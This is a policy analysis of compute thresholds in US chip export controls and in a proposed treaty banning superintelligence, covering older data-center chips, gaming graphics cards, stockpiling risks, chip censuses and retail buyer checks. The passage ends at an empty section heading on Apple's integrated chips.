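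In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials left the published thresholds unchanged, but they had effectively brought back link bandwidth, the measure they had dropped 18 months earlier, and added memory bandwidth. In July they reversed course and said they would grant the licenses.

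In the January 2026 revision, the government was willing for the first time to consider allowing sales to China of a chip well above the original threshold. Nvidia had been selling the H200 elsewhere since 2024 and did not design it for this rule. Its TPP is about 15,800 and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, both about a quarter below the rule's limits. BIS appears to have chosen limits that would admit this chip and exclude Nvidia's newest ones. Tang and Tran describe the other conditions: sales must not delay American orders, total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and the chips must pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff. They cite an estimate that China could buy nearly a million H200s on these terms.

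In November 2026, BIS tightened its rules again by extending the license requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS feared that buyers in those countries would pass chips on to China. It also began to control data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it formally withdrew most of a worldwide licensing system that the previous administration had issued in January 2025 and the current one had declined to enforce. None of the changes in the summary moves the per-chip performance thresholds.

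### Why the lines moved

When chip designers aim just below a threshold, officials usually tighten the rule. Nvidia reduced whichever feature BIS measured, first link speed and then arithmetic performance, and kept the features BIS did not measure. A treaty that scored chips only by TPP would encourage more products like the H20. A rule that covered any chip that is strong in even one respect would be harder to design around, but it would also cover more hardware that nobody wants to control.

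Ordinary hardware can pass a threshold without anyone intending it to. Apple's engineers wanted the G4 to run Photoshop quickly, and it passed 2,000 MTOPS as a side effect. Regulators usually respond by raising the threshold, because otherwise they would have to license products that millions of people buy. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, new desktop computers in 2004 performed at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, a civilian buyer in China would have needed a license for most of that range. Some gaming cards had likewise passed a TPP of 4,800 by 2023.

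Changes in policy can raise or lower a threshold even when the hardware stays the same. In December 2025, BIS would have presumed that it should refuse a license for the H200. By January 2026 that presumption had changed, although the chip's performance had not. Tang and Tran write that the government has never decided whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or influence the conditions under which it develops. In the 1990s, commercial aims also mattered. Congress had asked the Clinton administration how its 1999 threshold increase would affect national security, but GAO found that the administration had instead discussed the importance of a strong computer industry.

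These causes often combine. The H200 decision was a policy change, but it was easier to make because Nvidia had faster chips to sell and American data centers were already retiring their H200s.

### Whether a ban's threshold could move

The United States controls chip exports to stay ahead of its rivals. If American companies have much faster chips, selling China last year's model may preserve the lead. Supporters of an export threshold can therefore plausibly argue that it can rise with the technology and still serve its purpose.

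A ban's threshold depends on how much computation it takes to build something dangerous, and better games consoles do not increase that amount. Goodman and colleagues drew a similar limit for each military application. They pointed out that the computing power needed for a given task stays the same or gradually falls as methods improve, while the power of uncontrollable computers rises toward it. When the two met, the US government stopped trying to control that application and concentrated on more demanding ones, as it did in 1999 with some radar and aircraft design. A ban on superintelligence has only one application to prevent, so it cannot move on to more demanding ones.

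Performance thresholds for AI could have to fall very quickly. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, which would shrink it by a factor of 729 over six years. With the same number of uncovered chips, a TPP threshold of 4,800 would then have to fall below 7 to keep the same margin of safety, and any recent phone would exceed that. The threshold has to fall unless restrictions on research, like those in MIRI's draft, stop methods from improving.

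Lowering a threshold is much harder than raising one. When BIS tightened its rule in 2023, it stopped future sales, but Chinese companies kept the A800s and H800s they had already received. A treaty that lowered its threshold would have to deal with processors that people had already bought lawfully, perhaps by making owners register them or by buying them back. Delay would also do more harm than it does when a threshold is raised. The six-month wait in the 1997 law may have cost Apple some sales, but a six-month wait before a lower limit took effect would let people stock up on the chips it was about to cover. Under MIRI's draft, changes to the definition of an AI chip would also be delayed, because the draft's emergency powers do not cover them.

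Controlling production could remove some of the pressure to redraw the line, depending on which chips the controls cover. If factories stopped making only the chips above the threshold, customers would turn to the best ones below it, and designers would have even more reason to design chips just under it. If factories stopped making every processor useful for AI, nobody could design new chips to fit under the threshold and ordinary hardware would stop catching up with it, but people could no longer buy a new graphics card or, on a strict reading, a new phone. MIRI's draft falls between these options because it monitors AI chip production instead of stopping it. Some pressure would remain, because gaming cards and phone processors could keep improving unless the draft's limits on chip research also covered them.

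None of these production rules would affect the processors that people already own, which look difficult to control by Goodman's test. The number of H200s that China might buy under the 2026 policy is hundreds of times the number at which the companies in his study lost track of their machines. Gaming cards are also small, fairly cheap, sold in shops and easy to install. But large groups of data-center chips need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could look for the installations instead of individual chips.

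The governments in a ban would also have advantages that export officials lacked in the 1990s. They could regulate sales at home as well as abroad, which would close off the lawful domestic market as a source of leaks. They would probably tolerate higher costs if they believed that failure could mean human extinction. Goodman concluded that computers above a certain speed could be controlled and slower ones could not, but that was a judgment about what seemed worthwhile after the Cold War, and a ban could reasonably set the limit lower. Inspectors would still have trouble with older chips. As data centers replace their chips, the old ones pass to new owners whom the manufacturer may not know, and they remain as fast at arithmetic as when they were new.

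## Are older data-center chips worth covering?

Older data-center chips are accelerators from generations that are no longer their manufacturers' best. The US export test exempts some of them, including the V100, but anyone designing a ban on superintelligence has to consider these chips' absolute performance.

### Chips from 2016 to 2021

Nvidia announced the P100 in April 2016. It was the company's first chip with HBM2, an early generation of HBM, and with NVLink, a fast connection between GPUs. AIwire (2016) reported that a $129,000 server with eight P100s would reach 170 trillion FLOP/s. That is about a sixth of what one H100 can do. The V100 followed in 2017 with 640 tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying matrices, and its 16-bit speed was almost six times the P100's, according to NVIDIA's *Tesla V100 datasheet* (2017). The T4 of 2018 was a small 70-watt card, and the A100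 of 2020 was again a large chip for training.

Google's first TPU, from 2015, has a slightly higher TPP than the TPU v2 (736 versus 720), although it could only run finished models and the TPU v2 could also train them. Lynskey's *Google TPUs Series* lists the first TPU at 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. *Google’s Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) describes a machine with 256 TPU v2 chips and a speed of 11,500 trillion FLOP/s, or about 45 trillion per chip.

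Huawei released the Ascend 910 in August 2019 and called it more powerful than any other AI processor (Huawei, 2019). According to TechInsights, sanctions then stopped Huawei from getting the chip from its manufacturer, TSMC. AMD launched the MI250X, the fastest chip in its MI200 series, in November 2021.

The speeds and memory sizes below come mainly from manufacturers' documents. The last two columns show how many chips would exceed each limit in MIRI's current draft, based on the largest memory option.

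| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 16 H100-equivalents | Chips needed to exceed 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 16 | 339 | 748 | 81 |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16 or 32 | 2,000 | 127 | 41 |
| Google TPU v2 | 2017 | 45 | 16 | 720 | 353 | 81 |
| Nvidia T4 | 2018 | 65 | 16 | 1,040 | 244 | 81 |
| Google TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 32 | 1,968 | 129 | 41 |
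| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 256 | 32 | 4,096 | 62 | 41 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 4,992 | 51 | 17 |
| Google TPU v4 | 2020 | 275 | 32 | 4,400 | 58 | 41 |
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 383 | 128 | 6,128 | 42 | 11 |

Every chip in the table would reach the memory limit first, because older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A cluster of 41 V100s has only about 5 H100-equivalents of computing power, but MIRI's current draft would cover it. The version on the book's website, which has no memory limit, would let an owner keep 126 V100s together without registering them.

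This assumes that the chips count as AI chips under MIRI's test of purpose. AMD says the MI250X is designed to "supercharge HPC workloads", meaning high-performance computing such as scientific simulation. The chip's TPP is almost the same at 64 bits, the format used for that work, as at 16 bits. AMD could therefore argue that the MI250X, the fastest chip in the table, isn't an AI chip, even though it is a GPU.

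### Models trained on old chips

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on V100s using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's draft would allow a run of that size if inspectors approved it. Google trained PaLM, a 2022 model, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.5 times the level at which the draft prohibits training. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on A100s, and outside estimates put that run at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times that level.

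PaLM was trained on TPU v4 chips. A ban that used the main threshold in the US rules, a TPP of 4,800, would not cover them unless it added another test, such as performance density.

These developers needed many chips working together, which some old chips do very well. A single TPU v2 would have taken 60 to 400 days to train the models that Google used in its products, so Google's engineers built fast links into the chip. Norrie and colleagues tested six of Google's programs on 1,024 TPU v3 chips. Three ran at 99 percent of the speed they would reach if linking the chips caused no slowdown, and AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go, ran at 96 percent. The other two ran at only 40 and 14 percent.

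Google Cloud's *TPU v4* lists a full installation of 4,096 chips at 1.1 million trillion FLOP/s. At half that speed, the installation would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks. A full installation of TPU v3 chips would take about six months, and 500 V100s would take about a year. The T4 is less suitable for large training runs because its connection to other hardware runs at 32 gigabytes per second (NVIDIA 2018), about a tenth the speed of the V100's fastest links.

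Most new training methods are software, so they can also be used on old chips. A developer who repeated the GPT-3 training run on the same V100s with today's methods would get a much better model.

### Reasons to leave them out

Older chips use more electricity for each operation. The V100 draws up to 300 watts (NVIDIA, 2019), while the H100 draws up to 700 watts but is eight times as fast. For the same 16-bit arithmetic, the V100 needs about 3.4 times as much energy as the H100, and the P100 needs about 20 times as much, so cloud companies have good reason to replace these older chips when they can.

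But electricity would not be a large expense for someone determined to break a ban. A data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on V100s at half their peak speed would therefore use about 2.7 million kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost about $270,000, compared with about $80,000 on H100s. If the run took a year, it would draw about 300 kilowatts, which many ordinary commercial buildings can supply. Some old chips are also much more efficient than the V100. Google measured the TPU v4's maximum power at 192 watts, which puts its energy use per operation close to the H100's.

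An old chip usually has less memory than an H100, so a developer has to split a large model across more chips. But a group of old chips can have more total memory than a group of H100s with the same combined TPP. Matching the arithmetic of 16 H100s takes about 127 V100s, which at 32 gigabytes each have three times as much memory in total and twice the memory bandwidth. TPP therefore understates how useful old chips are for running finished models, as it does for the H20, although the old chips' slower links would offset part of the advantage.

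Some older chips can use short number formats. Nvidia's *A100 datasheet* lists speeds for 8-bit and 4-bit integers, and the T4 supports both formats too. The P100 and V100 largely can't use short formats, and their datasheets list no 8-bit speeds. None of the chips in the table supports the 8-bit floating-point format that Nvidia introduced with the H100. Training in that format makes an H100 up to six times as fast as an A100 working at 16 bits, instead of three times.

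The choice of unit also affects how much an old chip counts. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed alone. AMD lists the MI250, a slightly slower version of the MI250X, at 362 trillion operations per second at both 8 and 16 bits. The MI250 counts as 0.37 H100-equivalents by TPP but only 0.18 by Epoch AI's measure. If a treaty's annex adopted Epoch AI's measure, an owner could keep twice as many MI250s as under TPP before reaching the limit on computing power.

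Age is a better argument for an exemption. An exempt stock that nobody can add to will shrink as chips fail and spare parts become scarce. Old chips are also a small share of the world's computing power. Sales have grown so fast that, according to Epoch AI, chips shipped in the past two years would dominate the world's stock even if none ever wore out.

A small share can still be a large number of chips. Nvidia's revenue from data-center computing was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, and Epoch AI puts the price of an A100 at $10,000 to $15,000 in that period. Since A100s dominated sales until late 2022, Nvidia probably sold several hundred thousand that year. The argument that there are too few older chips to matter is much stronger for the P100, because about 3,000 of them would need a year to complete a prohibited run.

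### How long they stay in use

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's AI chips typically last three to six years, but calls the exact figures controversial. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that the chips are economically useful for only two or three years, because much better ones arrive so quickly. He accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by spreading the chips' cost over five or six years.

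Evidence from 2026 contradicts him, at least for the A100. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* that the cloud company CoreWeave announced a new contract with its second-quarter results, to rent out A100s until 2029, nine years after their launch. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, dismissed the idea that chips are broken and useless after three years. Companies can train models on their newest chips and run finished models on old ones. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* also attributes the A100's continued use to power constraints and older infrastructure. A building designed for A100s may not have the power and cooling for the newest servers, so its owner has a reason to keep the old ones running.

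Burry's argument depends on a steady supply of better chips. A ban that restricted the production or design of AI chips would slow that supply, and old chips would keep their value longer. Something similar has already happened in China, where the black-market price of used A100 servers tripled to as much as $82,000 after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). If such a server holds eight chips, that is about $10,000 per chip, roughly what a new A100 cost in 2023.

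Used data-center chips are also becoming easier to sell. In July 2026 the trading company Compute Exchange opened a market for used H100s and A100s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). A legitimate market could help inspectors if it had to report its sales. Otherwise, it would help move chips from a few large companies to many small owners, who would be much harder to trace.

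### A census of existing chips

Aarne and Petrie's security processor would be built into new AI chips. For chips that already exist, they propose a census based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. Owners would register their data-center chips, and inspectors would make random visits to check that each owner still had them and had not built a powerful unregistered cluster. Some chips could be sent back to be fitted with the new processor.

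They suggest a comparatively low performance threshold for registration, though they do not give a number. Keeping a registry costs little and would make controls much easier to extend if old chips proved more dangerous than expected. Officials would already know who owned the newly covered chips, which would ease one of the main difficulties with lowering a threshold. MIRI's draft, by contrast, requires countries to register clusters above its limits. A company with 40 V100s in each of ten cities might have no cluster to register, and nobody would have a record of the 400 chips if it later brought them together.

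Aarne and Petrie expect the census to achieve very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of data-center chips in a limited number of large facilities. Export controls already require many of these companies to keep records. The expectation is most convincing for Google's older TPUs, which Google kept in its own data centers and rented out. It is less convincing for P100s and V100s, because universities and small companies bought many of them years ago or acquired them second-hand.

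Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that perfect coverage would be very difficult, partly because governments could press companies to falsify their records. They think the missing computing power could be reduced to about the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. Even a small gap could matter under a ban. If a census missed 1 percent of 500,000 A100s, those 5,000 chips could complete a prohibited run in about 15 days at half speed. Someone would first have to gather them in one place or link them very well, so inspectors would still need to search for hidden clusters after the census.

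Registration seems worth the modest burden for everything from the V100 upward. A TPP threshold of 1,000 for data-center chips would also include the T4 and, of the chips in the table, would leave out only the P100 and TPU v2. Owners of a few old cards could keep using them as long as they reported when they sold or scrapped them. Registration would work best at the very start of a ban, while cloud companies still hold most of their A100s and before they are resold to many different owners.

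## Should gaming graphics cards be covered?

A census of data-center chips is feasible largely because a few companies bought most of them. Gaming graphics cards are harder to track because shops sell them individually to people who mostly want to play games. But the two fastest models have a higher TPP than the A100 and can run AI software without any changes.

### How close a gaming card comes to an H100

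The table compares Nvidia's last two flagship gaming cards, and the versions it made for China, with the H100. The figures come from Nvidia's specifications, except for the H100's price, which Nvidia does not publish. The $30,000 figure is roughly what buyers paid in 2023. Link speeds count both directions.

| Card | Year | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links (GB/s) | Price at launch |
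|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 5,285 | 24 | 1,008 | 64 | $1,599 |
| RTX 4090 D (China) | 2023 | 4,707 | 24 | 1,008 | 64 | 12,999 yuan |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 6,704 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 | $1,999 |
| RTX 5090 D (China) | 2025 | 4,750 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 | 16,499 yuan |
| RTX 5090 D V2 (China) | 2025 | 4,750 | 24 | 1,344 | 128 | 16,499 yuan |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,840 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 | about $30,000 |

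Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a figure that includes the doubling from sparsity. Removing that doubling and multiplying by the bit length of 4 gives a TPP of 6,704, or 42 percent of an H100's. The RTX 4090's TPP is a third of an H100's.

These scores overstate how well the cards can train models. Developers usually multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, and Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards do this at half speed. The limit is a commercial choice, since Nvidia's workstation cards with the same type of die run at full speed. With 32-bit totals, the RTX 4090 performs about 165 trillion operations per second, roughly a sixth of the H100's speed, and the RTX 5090 performs about 210 trillion, roughly a fifth.

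Slow links between cards are a bigger handicap in large training runs. Neither gaming card has NVLink, so data travels through a PC's ordinary expansion slot, at 7 percent of the H100's link speed for the RTX 4090 and 14 percent for the RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 compares much better when running a finished model that fits on one card, because it has more than half the H100's memory bandwidth.

Under MIRI's draft, gaming cards would reach the limit on computing power before the limit on memory, whereas older data-center chips would reach the memory limit first. It takes 48 RTX 4090s to exceed the computing limit of 16 H100-equivalents and 54 to exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. For the RTX 5090, it takes 38 and 41. A gamer with one card or a small studio with a dozen is far from either limit.

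A treaty that adopted the US single-chip threshold of 4,800 TPP would cover only these two GeForce models. The next fastest, the RTX 5080, has a TPP of about 3,600. The list may not grow soon, because TechSpot's *Another major GPU leaker says Nvidia's RTX 6000 series may not arrive* reports a rumor that the next generation could slip to 2028. No gaming card comes close to one H100-equivalent, the level for monitoring sales in the commentary on MIRI's draft.

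### The RTX 4090 and its Chinese versions

The RTX 4090 had been on sale for a year when BIS published its 2023 thresholds. Its performance score of 5,285 was 10 percent above the limit for gaming cards, so from November 2023 sales to China came under the lighter control, which requires advance notice to BIS. Press accounts usually call this a ban, and the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 still does in *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026). The rule is milder than a ban, but Nvidia had a mass-market product to sell, as Apple did with the G4, and designed a slower card instead.

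That card, the RTX 4090 D, came out at the end of December 2023. Nvidia switched off 11 percent of the matrix circuits, which brought the TPP down to 4,707, about 2 percent below the threshold. It left the memory and bandwidth unchanged. The cut also disabled some of the circuits that draw images, so Chinese buyers lost some speed in games.

Nvidia's RTX 5090 D has as many processing cores as the full RTX 5090 and runs games nearly as fast, but Nvidia capped its AI arithmetic at 2,375 trillion operations per second, down from 3,352 trillion. This gives it a TPP of 4,750. The V2 version, released in August 2025, has the same TPP but less memory and 25% less memory bandwidth. The US government had started in April 2025 to treat memory bandwidth as a reason to require a license for the H20.

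The difference between the RTX 4090's score of 5,285 and the Chinese version's 4,707 hardly matters for a ban, because someone who needed 100 RTX 4090s for a training run could use 113 of the Chinese version. But the RTX 5090 D shows that a manufacturer can reduce a card's AI performance by almost a third without spoiling it for games. A treaty could require a much deeper cut in new cards, but at some point players would notice, because games increasingly use the same matrix circuits as AI to sharpen images and generate extra frames.

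### What a stockpile could do

The most thorough study of these cards is Erich Grunewald's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, published in May 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. It examines how many cards Chinese buyers could accumulate to replace the data-center chips they can no longer import. Grunewald simulated stockpiling through 2035. He also reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing to judge how well the cards would work in large installations.

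In the baseline scenario, Chinese buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke stricter controls. IAPS considers this likely if China has trouble making its own chips and US policy on gaming cards doesn't change much. In the massive-investment scenario, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS calls this implausible, because the United States would probably respond, and uses it as an upper bound. In the improved-enforcement scenario, legal access shrinks and buyers also have to smuggle cards.

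A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would reduce that number to about a third. For comparison, developers at the time typically trained leading models on tens of thousands of data-center GPUs.

High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs, and IAPS estimates that they offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. The launch prices in the table give about the same range. Per unit of 16-bit speed, an RTX 4090 costs about a sixth as much as an H100, or a third as much if the running total must be kept in 32 bits.

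Some of that advantage would disappear in practice. IAPS estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast by 2035. The driver software, shape and warranty of gaming cards also don't suit data centers, and Nvidia's driver license prohibits using them there. IAPS thinks a substantial engineering effort could overcome these obstacles, leaving lower speed as the main drawback.

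Even so, IAPS forecast that the stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly. Within five years, it could train a model with as much computation as IAPS then expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It would not let China keep up with the leading developers, and would probably provide at most a fifth of the computing power China could get from chips it made itself. IAPS therefore expected Chinese companies to make a major effort only if domestic chips were scarce.

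The same forecast is more troubling for a ban on superintelligence, because GPT-4 took an estimated 20 times as much computation as MIRI's draft would allow. But the forecast assumes a buyer with a state's resources and a decade to buy the cards, and other countries might notice the purchases.

### What has happened since the study

The study cited news reports that Chinese workshops were already rebuilding gaming cards for AI. The workshops added memory or changed the cards' shape, since a standard RTX 4090 is too thick to pack tightly into a server and its fans blow hot air around inside the case. By 2025, sellers were openly offering RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. The conversion does not change the TPP, but it would take only 27 of these cards to exceed the memory limit in MIRI's draft, instead of 54 ordinary ones. An inspector who relied on Nvidia's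 specifications would count only half the memory in a cluster of rebuilt cards.

Gaming cards have lost most of their price advantage over data-center chips. According to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form*, buyers in October 2026 usually had to pay more than $7,000 for an RTX 5090, which is over three and a half times the launch price. At $7,000, the card offers less than twice as much 16-bit speed per dollar as an H100 did at its 2023 price. If the running total is kept in 32 bits, the card offers slightly less speed per dollar than the H100 did.

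Measured by TPP, data-center chips have pulled ahead of gaming cards faster than IAPS expected. The H100's TPP is 3.0 times that of the RTX 4090, a gaming card from the same year. In the next generation, Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000, or 5.4 times the RTX 5090's. Training speed also depends on other factors, so the comparison doesn't refute the forecast, but it suggests the gap could reach fivefold well before 2035.

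Chinese companies also obtained smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's computing power and equal to about two million RTX 4090s. IAPS had named smuggling as one of the factors that would determine whether buyers turned to gaming cards. Buyers who can get data-center chips have little reason to rebuild RTX 4090s for a large training run.

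An effective ban would remove that alternative. If inspectors tracked data-center chips and factories were supervised, gaming cards could become the best hardware a violator could buy freely. Their modest role in China since 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how people would use them under a treaty.

### Exempting the cards, or some of them

Aarne and Petrie, who propose putting a security processor in data-center chips, think gaming cards can probably stay outside the system if governments make reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. IAPS would also treat the cards differently from data-center chips for now. It advised BIS to keep the data-center criterion because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around, but to work toward one that could replace it.

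A contributor to MIRI's draft treaty tentatively expects it to cover the powerful desktop cards that Nvidia sells for AI, which are often within a factor of three of a data-center chip's performance. The draft itself leaves a technical body to define which chips are covered. The contributor thinks a ban on the very fastest gaming cards would be bearable, but that banning ordinary laptops would be extremely costly or impossible.

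Neither an exemption nor the IAPS approach, which concerns exports, would burden owners of gaming cards. IAPS does suggest that manufacturers void the warranty of cards they suspect are in data centers in certain countries, but that would not affect someone with a card at home. Covering desktop AI cards would affect more people, mainly professionals. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, for example, has the same type of die as the RTX 5090, three times the memory and a TPP of about 8,000. Nvidia sells it for AI, but also for film effects and engineering design, so whether it was designed "primarily for AI" is open to argument. Anyone who could no longer get one could buy three RTX 5090s, which together have the same amount of memory and more than twice the speed, so a rule that covered the RTX PRO 6000 and exempted the RTX 5090 would mostly change which of them people buy.

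The first of Aarne and Petrie's conditions might also limit what owners can run on their hardware. They suggest a small tax on chips that can run any software, or on fast networking, so that most new consumer hardware would resemble a games console, which makes it hard to run programs its manufacturer hasn't approved. People who only play games might not mind, but students and researchers who program their own cards would.

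Technical limits of this kind also have a poor record on hardware that people own. In 2021, Nvidia began selling gaming cards that slowed down during cryptocurrency mining. It later accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 miners had software that bypassed it on nearly all the affected cards. Nvidia's standard driver also prevents two RTX 4090s from exchanging data directly, but in April 2024 the start-up tiny corp published a modified version that allows it. A limit built into the chip, such as the absence of NVLink, is much harder to undo.

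None of these proposals would take back the cards that people already have. Aarne and Petrie think a recall would probably be impractical, and conclude that there is little point in restricting new cards, because malicious users would simply keep their old ones. Their claim about recalls is convincing. A government could offer to buy cards back, and a million cards at $7,000 each would cost $7 billion, which a coalition that believes human survival is at stake could afford. But the people the government worried about most would not sell, and it has no list of who they are.

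The conclusion about new cards is less certain. Restricting sales would do little in the first year, but it would stop the stock of cards from growing and getting faster while existing cards slowly wore out. Over a decades-long ban, that could matter a great deal. The major drawback is that millions of people would be unable to buy a better graphics card.

The main argument for exempting gaming cards is that governments could easily detect bulk buying. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies and data-center inspectors to notice quickly if a state or a large company used gaming cards on a large scale. A buyer who wanted enough cards to compete with the leading developers would have to buy a conspicuous share of all those on sale. Officials could also ask distributors to document that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers.

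This works well against the stockpiles in the IAPS study, but a violator of MIRI's draft would need far fewer chips. One H100 running at half speed would take about 64 years to perform the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP. If a gaming card is three times slower, as IAPS estimated for 2025, about 190 cards could finish in a year. Based on the RTX 5090's speed with 32-bit totals, about 300 would be needed. Those 300 cards would cost around $2 million at current prices and draw about 170 kilowatts, not counting cooling and the computers that hold them. A run on so many poorly linked cards would be difficult and probably slower than this, but a small company could easily afford them.

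Random checks on distributors could miss an order of that size. Suppose a distributor sells 30,000 cards, 300 of them to people acting for one buyer. A sample of 100 sales would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of those 300, and the inspector would still have to recognize the paperwork as false. If the buyer split the order evenly among ten such distributors, the chance at each would fall to about 10 percent.

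Aarne and Petrie accept that some people will get small amounts of computing power this way and use it to run or modify models. They are not very worried, because their scheme would keep the best models in protected data centers. But anyone can already download dozens of models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI's draft prohibits post-training at 10²³ FLOP, and about 30 RTX 5090s running at half speed could do that much in a year, though they would be too few to count as a covered cluster.

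The exemption therefore seems right for a card in someone's home, but a ban needs a much stricter condition on stockpiling than Aarne and Petrie had in mind, because a few hundred cards could be enough to break the ban. At a minimum, gaming cards should count toward a cluster's size at their full score, whatever their makers designed them for, and dealers should keep records that let officials connect many small purchases.

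### A test at the shop counter

One American retailer has started to keep such records. At the end of September 2026, a customer at the Micro Center store in Tustin, California, had to sign a document before buying a ready-made PC with an RTX 5090. TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form* calls the document the "advanced computing product purchaser declaration". According to TechSpot, the store manager said the process was two days old.

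Micro Center requires buyers to give their full legal name, address, phone number and email address and to show a government photo ID. The store scanned one customer's driver's license. Morales (2026) reports in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* that buyers must also disclose where they will install the product. According to 快科技, they must do so only when someone else will use the product, and must then also name that person and explain the intended use. All buyers must promise that the product will stay in the United States.

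According to 快科技, the form has no space for the card's serial number. *Exporttilalom* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, reports that the store manager told the customer that the hardware was traceable by serial number and that the buyer accepted criminal liability. Both accounts could be true if the store records the number with the receipt. But an investigator who found an RTX 5090 in Shenzhen could not identify the person who had promised to keep it in California from the signed declaration alone.

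The promise is also weak once someone else has the card. The headline in 快科技 says the form prohibits resale, but the wording TechSpot describes seems to cover only sales that take the product out of the country. A buyer could presumably sell the PC to a neighbor, who hasn't signed the form. TechSpot raises the same problem with systems that are stolen or sold second-hand years later.

No law appears to require the declaration, which TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) describes as consistent with federal guidance on preventing diversion but apparently not a federal mandate. Micro Center had not given its reasons when the reports appeared. American prosecutors had recently charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, so a retailer had good reason to want evidence that it had been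 careful. One person reported filling out a longer form at a different retailer in the summer of 2025, but a smuggler could choose a shop that doesn't ask for one.

Two customers claimed that Micro Center refused to sell them an RTX 5090 because they had bought one before. If that is its policy, it may limit stockpiling more than the declaration does, since someone who wanted 300 cards would have to recruit 300 people or visit many different chains. TechRadar reports that some customers welcomed the paperwork because they hoped it would keep out scalpers, who buy cards to resell at a profit. Others found it annoying or pointless.

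The episode suggests that checking buyers' identities is practical for a product that costs $7,000 and is often out of stock. A treaty would also need to make retailers record serial numbers in a shared register and make owners report resales, much as they do with cars. The same rules would have to apply in every country that sells the cards. This seems a tolerable amount of administration for the two GeForce models above a TPP of 4,800. If the threshold fell to 2,400, shops would have to do the same for many mid-priced cards and the laptops that contain them.

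## What about Apple's chips and other integrated processors?

A register of RTX 5090 buyers would leave out Apple's computers, which have no graphics card. They use an integrated chip, a single package that holds the general-purpose processor (CPU), the graphics processor and a small AI unit, all sharing the same memory. Phones, games consoles and some Windows PCs also use integrated chips. These chips are slow at arithmetic compared with data center chips, but several have more memory than an H100, so they can run models far too large for a gaming card.

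### One pool of memory

A graphics card has its own memory, separate from the computer's main memory. If a model doesn't fit in the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes, the PC has to keep the rest in main memory and either send it to the card through the expansion slot or run that part on the CPU, and both are slow.

*GreenBench* (2026), a study of energy use, ran models on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Pro chip. The chip's CPU, graphics processor and AI unit (the Neural Engine) share 48 gigabytes of memory, so the computer doesn't have to copy the model from one memory to another. Models with up to about 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, fit in that memory if the user compresses each parameter to 4 bits.

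Apple's chips use a low-power type of memory that is also common in phones. It is slower than HBM but cheaper, so a manufacturer can install more of it. The M4 Max's memory bandwidth is 546 gigabytes per second, about a sixth of the H100's, although *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (2026) calls it "comparable to high-end datacenter GPUs". The M4 Max can have up to 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80.

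### Estimating the scores

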